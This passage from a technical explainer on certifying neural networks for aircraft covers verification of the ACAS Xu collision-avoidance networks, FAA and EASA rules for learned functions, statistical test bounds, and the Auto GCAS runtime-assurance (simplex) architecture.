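2. For each region, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This calculation is exact, because the speeds and the rate of turn are fixed during that second.
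3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on each grid point. Keep only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which proves that the region is safe, or until the aircraft are far enough apart to be at the start of an encounter. The second outcome gives a complete path to a collision.

The search rounds the networks' inputs, so it covers a slightly different controller. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each path they found on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they could make the grid finer and search again.

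Searches on a server with 128 virtual processors usually found a collision within a minute. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. The networks would satisfy a property that only requires a turn in this situation, and the aircraft would still collide.

In another, more worrying case, the intruder is catching up from behind and the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path. The networks turn the ownship back into that path and cause a collision that would not have happened without them. In a third case, the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. When it changes, the intruder is passing directly behind the ownship, and the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump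 causes the collision.

Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters with constant vertical separation and another 150 million with shrinking vertical separation. They found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs in the first set and 0.07 in the second. Every collision in the first set involved an intruder flying faster than 927 feet per second. The backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second, in an encounter that lasted 159 seconds.

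Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which the system is safe. They proved in 32 minutes that no collision is possible when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. But 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, so the result would help few uncrewed aircraft. They found another collision at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

The safety proof also applies only to networks with rounded inputs. Engineers could make it apply in flight by building the rounding into the controller, which would then behave like a very large table. Bak and Tran expect the rounding to reduce performance only slightly and suggest that it could help with certification.

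The networks Bak and Tran tested were early research prototypes, and the ACAS Xu standard uses tables. They do not report what the original table would have done in the same encounters. Some of the collisions may come from the compression, and others from the table's own logic or the limited range of the system.

Verifiers can handle some closed-loop properties directly if engineers build the vehicle's motion into the network. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses this approach for control tasks with two to six state variables. The tools must prove that a vehicle that starts in a safe region never leaves it, and three tools solved all 12 problems. These systems are much simpler than an aircraft controlled by switching among 45 networks.

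### Using the network only where it agrees with the table

Engineers who already trust the table can use it to limit what the networks do. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues (2021) treat the table as the requirement and look for every place where a network might depart from it.

The input space is divided into boxes whose corners are the table's grid points. For each box, a verifier finds every advisory the network could issue anywhere inside. The network passes if each of these advisories also appears in the table at one of the box's corners. So if the table has "strong left" at every corner, the network must advise "strong left" throughout the box.

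The aircraft carries the networks, a list of the boxes that failed, and the part of the table that covers those boxes. Each second, the system runs a simple check of whether the current state lies in a failed box. If so, it uses the table; otherwise, it uses the network. This resembles the simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from an untrusted main controller to a trusted backup, but here engineers determine exactly where to switch before flight.

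Damour and colleagues first ran DeepPoly, a fast verifier that can prove agreement but cannot confirm a disagreement. This run took about 15 minutes. Reluplex and a similar tool then ran for 48 to 63 hours on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided.

The earlier ACAS Xu networks failed in so many boxes that the list would take up 974 KB. Damour and colleagues trained new networks to copy the table as closely as possible. They encouraged overfitting, which designers normally avoid, because the table already contains every case that matters. The list for these networks needs about 4 KB, enough for roughly 170 boxes. Pagetti (2023), presenting the same line of research, reported that using networks reduced the overall size from 4 GB to 3 MB.

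The check covers only part of what ACAS Xu does. Damour and colleagues assumed no vertical separation and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder, which left 304,000 boxes. They argue that these speeds are usually the worst case. But the collisions that Bak and Tran found depended strongly on speed, and many involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder.

Covering every speed would take about 36.8 billion boxes, 121,000 times as many as in the original check. At the same rate, the work would take more than 600 years instead of 48 hours. Today's verifiers are much faster and can run on many computers at once, but the number of boxes would still be a serious obstacle.

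Agreement in every box is also not a closed-loop proof. In 87 per cent of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, so the network must match it exactly. In the others, the network may switch advisories slightly earlier or later than the table. This puts the aircraft on a slightly different path, which may lead to different advisories later. Damour and colleagues therefore also compare the two systems in simulated encounters. A network that agrees with the table will also repeat any mistakes in it.

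The design depends on having a trusted table of answers for every situation before training begins. Engineers could compute that table for ACAS Xu because seven numbers describe an encounter. No such table exists for a controller that works from camera images.

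## A neural network agreed with the FAA and the draft rules for machine learning in aircraft

The ACAS Xu networks were research prototypes. A smaller network with a much less critical job, suggesting cruising altitudes to pilots, has come closer to certification. Collins Aerospace, a US avionics maker, has agreed with the FAA on how to show that this network meets the airworthiness rules. The agreement covers only this one function. General rules for learned functions are still in draft, and regulators disagree about what to examine under them.

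### An altitude adviser at Level D

Collins's function, called Recommended Cruise Level, suggests the best altitude for an airliner to the pilot. That altitude depends on the aircraft's weight and the wind, among other things, and changes as the aircraft burns fuel. Collins used a compact neural network in place of the algorithm that normally finds it, which needs a lot of computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so a bad one should have only minor effects, which puts the function at Level D.

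*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports a panel discussion in which Kyle Ford of Collins said the function gave pilots nothing new. He said Collins chose it to find out whether a neural network could get through certification.

Collins first sent the FAA a white paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, it covered:

- **Design and intended use.** Collins described the network's architecture and its operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work.
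- **Training.** Collins explained where the data came from, how its engineers selected and prepared them, and which tools and settings they used.
- **Test results.** These showed how accurate and reliable the trained network was, and whether it met the requirements for an advisory function.

After more than a year of work, the two sides recorded their agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle certification questions that its existing guidance does not cover. The paper, numbered SP06883WI-Q, applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network got no easier treatment for being only one part of a larger program.

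An issue paper establishes what evidence the FAA will accept, but a company still needs approval for the product itself. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that the function has received that approval or entered service.

The agreement shows that the FAA will accept data, training records and test results as evidence for a neural network. It is a limited precedent for more critical functions. Neural networks conflict least with DO-178C at Level D, so Collins did not have to replace the objectives that fit them worst. An altitude adviser is also easy to check, because the conventional algorithm can supply a reference answer for any case.

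### Networks that stay fixed and networks that keep learning

Collins stops changing the network after training and verifying it. Ford described the result as "Same input, same output every time." The FAA calls this a "learned" system. Engineers may use data collected in service to train a better version, but the FAA notes that having to assure each update limits how often they can release one. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, who spoke on the same panel, hopes that regulators and industry will find a way to approve periodic updates without full recertification.

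For a "learning" system, engineers would have to assure the learning process itself, and the FAA suggests that this may require new regulations, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification. The network could learn something false, for example from a faulty sensor, and become worse than the version that engineers approved. Two aircraft of the same type would also soon have different controllers.

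Whether a network keeps learning is separate from how it was trained. A network can train by reinforcement over millions of simulated flights and then never change again. The FAA would class it as "learned", like the altitude adviser.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The FAA is working from individual projects towards general guidance, whereas the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance, which it publishes in a series of concept papers. The papers are not binding, but companies can use them to prepare for certification. EASA published the latest final version, Issue 02, in March 2024.

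The central idea is learning assurance, which is all the planned work developers do to find and correct errors in the learning process. This work has to give enough confidence that the network meets its requirements, handles inputs not in its training data and tolerates small disturbances.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements lead down the left side to the code, and tests lead back up the right side to the complete system. For machine learning, EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. EUROCAE and SAE International have adopted the same shape for a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In simplified form, the work runs as follows:

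1. Engineers write requirements for the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more networks and the data processing around them. They also define its operational design domain.
2. They collect data, check that the data are correct and cover the domain, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train candidate networks and use the validation data to choose among them.
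4. They check the chosen network against its requirements on the test data. This completes the first V.
5. They convert the network for the flight computer and develop the software and hardware that run it under the existing standards, including DO-178C.
6. They test the result on the flight computer and then in the complete system.

Developers also record how they produced each version, from the raw data through the training runs to the final weights. If the network makes a mistake in service, investigators can use this record to look for the cause.

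No such record can link a requirement to a particular weight. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, says the draft offers a partial substitute by treating the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers cannot point to the rule that produced an output, but they can show that the output occurred under conditions the system was built to handle. This is a much weaker claim, because a network can still be wrong in those conditions.

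### What test results prove about new inputs

Issue 02 calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than on the ones that engineers have already tried. The simplest kind comes from statistics. Suppose that engineers run a finished network on n independent test examples and count how often it is wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is no higher than

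observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points. If the network was wrong in 0.5 per cent of the tests, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 1.7 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The bound holds only if the test data played no part in training or choosing the network. If engineers try 20 networks on the same 10,000 examples and keep the best, that network may have scored well by chance. To account for this, they have to replace 1/δ with 20/δ, which raises the margin to 1.7 points. This is why the process keeps validation and test data separate.

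The examples also have to be independent and come from the same conditions as future flights. Consecutive frames from one camera on one approach are nearly identical, so 10,000 of them are much weaker evidence than 10,000 separate approaches.

Even a sound bound limits only the average error. If one example in a thousand shows a wet runway at dusk and the network fails on every such example, its overall error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Engineers therefore need to know which conditions are important and have enough examples of each.

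Theory can also bound the error from the training data alone, using a measure of how complex a function the network could represent. These bounds have to hold for every network that training might have produced, so for large networks they are often too loose to be useful. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine such analysis with extensive testing. EASA sponsored the MLEAP research project to look for practical methods, and according to its report, several parts of the guidance still need research before anyone can say how to comply with them.

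### Whether the network that flies matches the one that trained

All this evidence may concern the network as it ran on the ground, and converting the network for the flight computer can change its outputs. Engineers may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, or use a processor that adds numbers in a different order. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

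Small differences can change a decision. If an altitude adviser scores one altitude at 0.504 and another at 0.496, a flight computer that keeps two decimal places will treat them as equal.

EASA's guidance requires developers to document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour. They can measure the largest difference between the outputs of the original and converted networks, and how often the final decision changes. They can also repeat the performance tests on the converted network. EASA's joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of vision systems for aircraft, treated it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after conversion (EASA and Daedalean, 2021).

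Ordinary software testing under DO-178C cannot by itself show that the network running in the aircraft matches the one engineers trained. It can show that the code implements the description programmers received, but that description may already differ from the trained network. The draft of ED-324 therefore places the comparison between the two networks after integration, when the network runs in the complete software or system.

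Comparing the two versions on test inputs can't guarantee that they match closely on other inputs. For a small network, a verifier like those researchers used on ACAS Xu could in principle prove that they never differ by more than a set amount within a given input range. If the network steers the vehicle, engineers also have to compare complete simulated flights, because a tiny difference in commands changes the vehicle's path and therefore the network's next inputs.

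Approval covers a particular combination of network, hardware and software. If a manufacturer changes the processor, EASA's guidance requires it to analyze which evidence it must produce again. Developers need to qualify their training tools only if they want to use the training process as evidence, and EASA prefers that they rely on checks of the finished network instead.

### Judging the process or the finished network

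Nevertheless, the FAA thinks the draft joint standard puts too much emphasis on how developers produce a network and too little on the resulting network. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them. The examples here only illustrate the characteristics and are not Collins's actual requirements.

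| Characteristic | What it describes | Example for an altitude adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Average difference from the altitude that the conventional algorithm recommends |
| Behaviour | What the network does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What it suggests if someone enters an impossible weight |
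| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use | Likely difference on a flight that is not in the data |
| Level of confidence | How good the network's calculation is, in statistical terms | 95 per cent confidence that the difference is below 1,000 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | Change in the suggestion when the weight rises by 1 per cent |
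| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Whether the data include light aircraft in strong headwinds |

A good reason to measure the finished network is that training usually starts from random weights, so a team can repeat the same process with the same data and get two different networks, one of which may be worse. Records of the process would look equally good for both. Ford similarly wants regulators to judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses.

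The US Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) goes further and wants regulators to judge the role of machine learning within the whole system, not regulate the model itself. It also argues that a learned function should face no stricter requirements than a conventional one with the same risk. That is fair for the level of safety required, but showing that a neural network meets that level may need different evidence, because a single test can achieve full structural coverage of the network and prove almost nothing.

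Those who favour examining the process reply that examining the finished network is not enough. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. The reliability of a test score depends on the test data, and nobody can tell from the network whether those data were independent or left out winter flights. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defends the draft as a systematic way to limit development errors and unintended behaviour. The committee also calls its approach performance-based. Developers set requirements for performance, data quality and process at the level of the whole system.

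The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. EASA requires tests of the finished network, and the FAA's sixth characteristic, data completeness, depends on how developers collected their data. They differ most over which kind of evidence should count when the other is insufficient, and that depends on how critical the function is.

At Level C, the worst failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 300,000 hours without such a failure. A hundred airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year could record that much data in a year. The same fleet would need a century at Level B and 10,000 years at Level A. Measuring the finished network can therefore provide much of the safety evidence at Levels C and D, but at Levels A and B confidence has to come from elsewhere. For conventional software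 it comes largely from the development process, but no training process has a comparable track record.

Because of the dispute, a company that sells in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the expense could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which the FAA and EASA accept each other's findings.

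### Levels and training methods outside the draft rules

The joint standard was meant to settle much of this. The committee began work in 2019. SAE International's first ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments from members. That August the committee still aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The page gives the committee's next meeting as 7 December 2026. The target for a companion report of worked examples has moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

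The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that are trained by supervised learning, stay fixed in service, and have an assurance level of C or lower. Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the correct answer. Developers cannot use the standard for functions that the hazard analysis puts at Level A or B, and the committee has not agreed on any guidance for those levels.

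EASA announced a similar limit with its earlier guidance. At first, it would accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and it would not accept them at Levels A or B. Developers also may not claim a lower level for a network merely because it is part of a larger system. The newest documents change some of these rules.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed regulation on AI, NPA 2025-07. It responds to the EU's AI Act, a general law under which aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal sets out general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual parts of aviation.

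The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which EASA calls AI Levels 1 and 2. These levels are based on how much authority people hand over, unlike the letters A to E, which indicate how serious a failure could be. At Level 1, the human makes every decision, as with the altitude adviser. At Level 2, the system can decide and act under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention, as a controller that lands an aircraft without a pilot would.

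Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. EASA's guidance therefore no longer addresses only supervised learning, although the extension is still a draft. The announcement does not mention any change to the exclusion of Levels A and B. The rulemaking task behind NPA 2025-07 is based on the older Issue 02, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

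The draft would also change how EASA sets assurance levels. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system that makes flying safer overall could have its level lowered by one. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures, and a special board would judge each case. Certification has traditionally considered only the harm a failure could do, so a system like an emergency landing function got no credit for the accidents it prevents.

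No European approval has clearly followed yet. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun warnings as a likely first use, followed by traffic detection. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists the agency's recent work on AI but mentions no approval.

The FAA has not set its limits in the same way. In its roadmap, it proposes starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects and moving to more serious ones with experience. But it also says Level D may be enough on small uncrewed aircraft, even for systems that could cause a loss of control. The FAA could therefore approve a learned controller for a small drone many years before anyone considers one for an airliner.

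Researchers are already working on the higher levels. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a system that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. Its developers designed an earlier version to meet Level D, then raised it to Level C by using two different neural networks. The second network helps only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first. Independently written programs have often failed together, and two networks that learn from the same images may share gaps.

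*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), which GE researchers wrote for the FAA, addresses the highest assurance level, DAL A. It uses the Overarching Properties, an alternative to long lists of objectives. Developers must show that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system carries it out, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The third is especially hard to show for a neural network, because the same weights produce both wanted and unwanted behaviour. The report is research and does not mean the FAA has approved such a system.

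### Assurance for reinforcement learning

Under these limits, the draft standard covers training a landing controller to imitate an expert solver, because the network learns from examples with correct answers. It does not cover training a network of the same size and shape by reinforcement learning. For passenger aircraft, a landing controller would probably belong at Level A, so the draft would exclude both networks.

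Reinforcement learning deserves separate treatment. The W-shaped process begins with a data set that engineers can inspect before training. In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own experience by acting in a simulator, and that experience changes as the network improves. An inspector would have to examine the simulator and the range of situations in it. According to the essay on Proposed Issue 03, the draft extends the first V from data to scenarios, which would suit this kind of training.

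Engineers need to check the reward separately, because a badly chosen reward affects everything the network learns, while a wrong label affects only one example. If the formula penalises fuel use too heavily relative to a hard touchdown, the network may learn to land hard, and more training will reinforce that behaviour. Engineers therefore have to test the trained controller against the original safety requirements, because a high reward does not prove that it meets them.

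Some of the FAA's six characteristics are also harder to measure. Measuring precision requires comparing an output with an expected output, which reinforcement learning doesn't supply. For a landing, engineers could compute optimal commands on the ground and use those as the expected outputs, but a safe controller may reasonably depart from them to keep more thrust in reserve. It makes more sense to judge whole flights by touchdown speed, remaining fuel and distance from the target. Each simulated flight then counts as one test example, however many commands it contains.

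*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents a method for assembling such evidence. It adapts AMLAS, a method from the University of York that the committee behind ED-324 also consulted. Developers using AMLAS work from the safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, building part of an assurance case at each stage. With the adapted version, AMLAS-RL, they build the case through repeated rounds of work.

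That paper's example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting anything. Unlike an aircraft, such a vehicle can usually stop if something goes wrong. The method can show which claims the case needs, but developers still have to find evidence strong enough to support them.

The official work is at an earlier stage. EUROCAE plans to publish a report in June 2027 on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, and the committee intends to cover the method in the standard's second issue.

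## Automatic ground collision avoidance and the simplex architecture

For the critical functions that the draft joint standard excludes, engineers can also leave the neural network unproven and add a simpler, trusted controller that takes over before the network can cause an accident. Hundreds of F-16 fighters already use this kind of arrangement, but with a human pilot as the main controller.

### How the system recovers an F-16

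In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

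The system repeats the same steps throughout the flight:

1. It uses GPS and other navigation data to predict the path that the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, with a safety margin added.
3. If the path clears the terrain, it does nothing. If the path touches the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
4. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

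The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow during a recovery rather than the path it is currently on. If a pilot dives straight at a mountain, the system does not react as long as a pull-up would still clear it, which lets the system wait until the last safe moment to intervene.

The F-16 always uses the same escape manoeuvre. A computer could work out a better one for each situation, but a single manoeuvre can be tested thoroughly and requires less computation in flight. Pilots also learn the same recovery in training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity helped pilots trust the system.

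### Preventing collisions comes third

The system has three requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation.
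3. **Prevent collisions.**

This order makes sense because an unwanted 5 g pull-up can itself cause an accident, for example during refuelling behind a tanker. The system therefore stays inactive during refuelling and landing, when the aircraft is too slow, when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, and when a required subsystem has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the whole system off.

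To find out when pilots would consider a recovery a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, engineers decided that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still work, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This limit also matters for safety, because pilots may turn the system off if it intervenes when it shouldn't. One pilot thought that a single false recovery would probably lead them to do so.

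### Tests and rescues

Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s, but the US Air Force halted the programme. A review that began in 2003 found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. According to Shapiro, the tests that followed ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were typical of real emergencies, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.18 per cent of recoveries would fail.

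The system entered service on F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop it, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so one count may be older. Shapiro reports that the Air Force had expected the system to save ten lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s, a number it has already passed.

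In some of these rescues, the pilot helped. The student in the Arizona case regained consciousness during the pull-up and pulled harder, according to Lockheed Martin. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that two other pilots had also regained consciousness and helped. But all three might have hit the ground before they could act if the system had not already started the recovery.

AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Other fighters, including the F-22 and F-35, also have it. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install the system on F-16s.

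### The simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of the simplex architecture, which combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. Lui Sha described this architecture in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, explains that the system keeps the safety of the backup and gains the features of the main controller.

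Sorting a list shows the idea in its simplest form. A fast but unproven program sorts the list, and a second program checks the result. If any item is out of order, a slow but proven program sorts the list again, so a mistake only causes a delay.

An aircraft's monitor cannot wait for a bad result in this way, because by then it may be too late to recover. It has to check whether the aircraft is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the backup controller can keep it safe. This set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not crashed yet, but no driver could prevent it from crashing.

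In an F-16, the pilot is the main controller, and the roll and pull-up are the backup. The monitor compares the predicted recovery path with the terrain. In a system with a learned controller, a neural network would take the pilot's place.

### Why the vehicle stays safe

The safety argument has three premises:

1. The vehicle starts in the recoverable set.
2. The monitor switches to the backup before the vehicle can leave the set, allowing for delays and sensor errors.
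3. From any state in the set, the backup keeps the vehicle inside it.

At each check, the monitor predicts the state the main controller's command would put the vehicle in. If that state is in the recoverable set, the monitor lets the command through, and the vehicle is still in the set at the next check. If not, the backup takes over and, by the third premise, keeps the vehicle in the set. Since the vehicle started in the set, it is in the set at every check of the flight. Every state in the set is safe, so the vehicle is always safe.

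None of the premises depends on how the main controller works. The controller could be a pilot, a network with 2,500 weights or one with billions, and engineers can retrain it without repeating the proof. The argument is also a form of closed-loop verification, unlike the proofs about single ACAS Xu advisories.

### How much height a recovery takes

Suppose that an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second over flat ground. The backup can accelerate it upwards at 40 metres per second squared, which is about what remains of a 5 g pull after gravity. Stopping the descent takes

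v²/2a = 100²/80 = 125 metres.

If half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of the pull-up, the aircraft loses another 50 metres. With this delay, it is in the recoverable set only if it is at least 175 metres above the ground.

The monitor needs additional height to allow for sensor errors. If the measured altitude could be 10 metres too high and the measured descent rate 2 metres per second too low, the total rises from 175 to 191 metres. The main controller may also increase the height needed by accelerating the aircraft downwards during the delay. With perfect sensors, a downward acceleration of 10 metres per second squared for that half second would raise the total from 175 to 189 metres.

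At 100 metres per second, the 1.5-second limit is equivalent to 150 metres, so a recovery that starts above 325 metres would count as a nuisance. Allowances for the sensors, the map and the main controller must all fit between 175 and 325 metres.

The height needed grows quickly with speed. The Arizona F-16 fell at an average of more than 270 metres per second, at which the same formula gives about 1,050 metres (3,400 feet). In the two other rescues that Popular Science describes, the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground.

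### Computing the recoverable set

A single formula was enough for this example because only height and descent rate mattered. For more complicated vehicles, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that never increases while the backup is in control, so if it starts below some value, it stays below that value.

Hobbs and colleagues use a system with a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The backup accelerates it by −x₁ − x₂. They choose the function

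V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

Under the backup, V changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is never positive. If V starts at or below 1, it therefore stays there, and all states with V at most 1 lie within the limits. These states form an ellipse that covers about 69 per cent of the allowed square. The backup could also recover from some states outside the ellipse, but the monitor would treat them as unrecoverable and switch earlier than necessary.

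A computer can find a less cautious set by dividing the state space into a grid and working out which points are recoverable. This works when the state consists of two or three quantities, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of quantities. With 100 values for each, two quantities need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. The state of a rigid aircraft has 12 quantities, which describe its position, velocity, attitude and rate of rotation.

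Auto GCAS simulates the recovery only from the aircraft's current state, the only one that matters at that moment, so it doesn't have to compute the whole set. The simulation has to end in a state that engineers already know is safe, because otherwise the danger might come just after it stops. An aeroplane could end by circling at a safe height, and a helicopter or car by stopping in a safe place.

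A long simulation is less reliable than a short one, because small errors in the model or the measured state grow over time. Engineers can shorten the simulation by computing a larger safe end region before flight. The simulation can also miss a collision between two of its time points.

### Filtering commands instead of switching

A switch leaves the main controller alone until the last moment and then overrides it completely. Hobbs and colleagues compare this with a filter that changes each command as little as possible. The filter relies on a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on its boundary. If the main controller asks for the command u₀, the filter finds the command u that minimises

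‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ + αh ≥ 0.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets the vehicle approach the boundary, but h may fall only more and more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all at the boundary. If the vehicle's acceleration depends linearly on the command, choosing the command is a convex problem, and a solver will find an answer whenever one exists.

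Take the descending aircraft again, but ignore the delay. Let y be its height, v its descent rate and u its upward acceleration, which can be at most 40. The function

h = 80y − v²

is zero when a full pull-up would stop the aircraft exactly at the ground. Since y falls at the rate v, and v falls at the rate u, we get ḣ = 2v(u − 40). The filter's condition becomes

u ≥ 40 − αh/2v.

Suppose that α is 0.5 per second and the main controller wants to keep descending at 100 metres per second. The two methods then command these upward accelerations if the aircraft is still descending at that rate when it reaches each height:

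| Height (m) | Switch (m/s²) | Filter (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0 | 5 |
| 200 | 0 | 25 |
| 125 | 40 | 40 |

The filter first changes the command at 325 metres, two seconds before the switch would act. That is half a second too early by the Auto GCAS standard, although the change is slight at first. Raising α to 2 delays the first change until 175 metres, but the filter then has to change the command more abruptly.

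Researchers disagree about which method gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues favour the filter, because a switch can flip back and forth when the vehicle is near the boundary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn that small fluctuations near the boundary can also turn a filter's constraint on and off and make its commands jitter. Noisy sensors make both problems worse. With a switch, designers can let the backup keep control until the danger has passed, as Auto GCAS does.

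Designers who use the filter still have to do the hardest part of the work, finding a suitable h, which amounts to computing a recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller in case the solver finds no solution. If the vehicle's acceleration doesn't depend linearly on the command, the problem may be non-convex, and Jäger and colleagues note that it is then hard to guarantee a solution in time.

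Designers could instead blend the two controllers by gradually shifting from one command to the other. This can be dangerous when the commands conflict. If the main controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the average of their commands leads straight into it.

A switch is also easier to test than a filter. Pilots could fly the F-16's recovery 1,670 times because it is always the same manoeuvre, whereas a filter's response also depends on the main controller's commands.

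### Where the premises fail

The first premise fails if the vehicle is already outside the recoverable set when protection begins. An F-16 flying too slowly may be unable to pull up at 5 g, so Auto GCAS stays inactive and warns the pilot. A learned controller could bring an aircraft into such a state without breaking any rule the monitor checks. The monitor would therefore have to guard against low speed as well as collision with the ground.

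The second premise depends on the sensors. If the main controller and the monitor use the same faulty altitude, the controller may fly too low and the monitor will not detect the error. A sensor fault can also make the backup itself dangerous. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an inertial navigation failure must not allow Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks that its components are still sending data and that the values are reasonable. The 737 MAX crashes began with false readings from a single sensor. If the main controller works from camera images, finding an independent source of information for the monitor is a separate problem.

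False alarms do not invalidate the proof, since the vehicle stays in the recoverable set. But they can defeat the purpose of the system if crews turn it off, or if the backup takes over so often that the main controller is useless. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the application. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because an unnecessary reopening does little harm.

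When the recoverable set is too hard to compute, engineers use a smaller set that they can prove is safe. The monitor switches to the backup controller whenever the vehicle leaves this smaller set, which often causes false alarms. If engineers guess a larger set instead, the monitor may switch too late.

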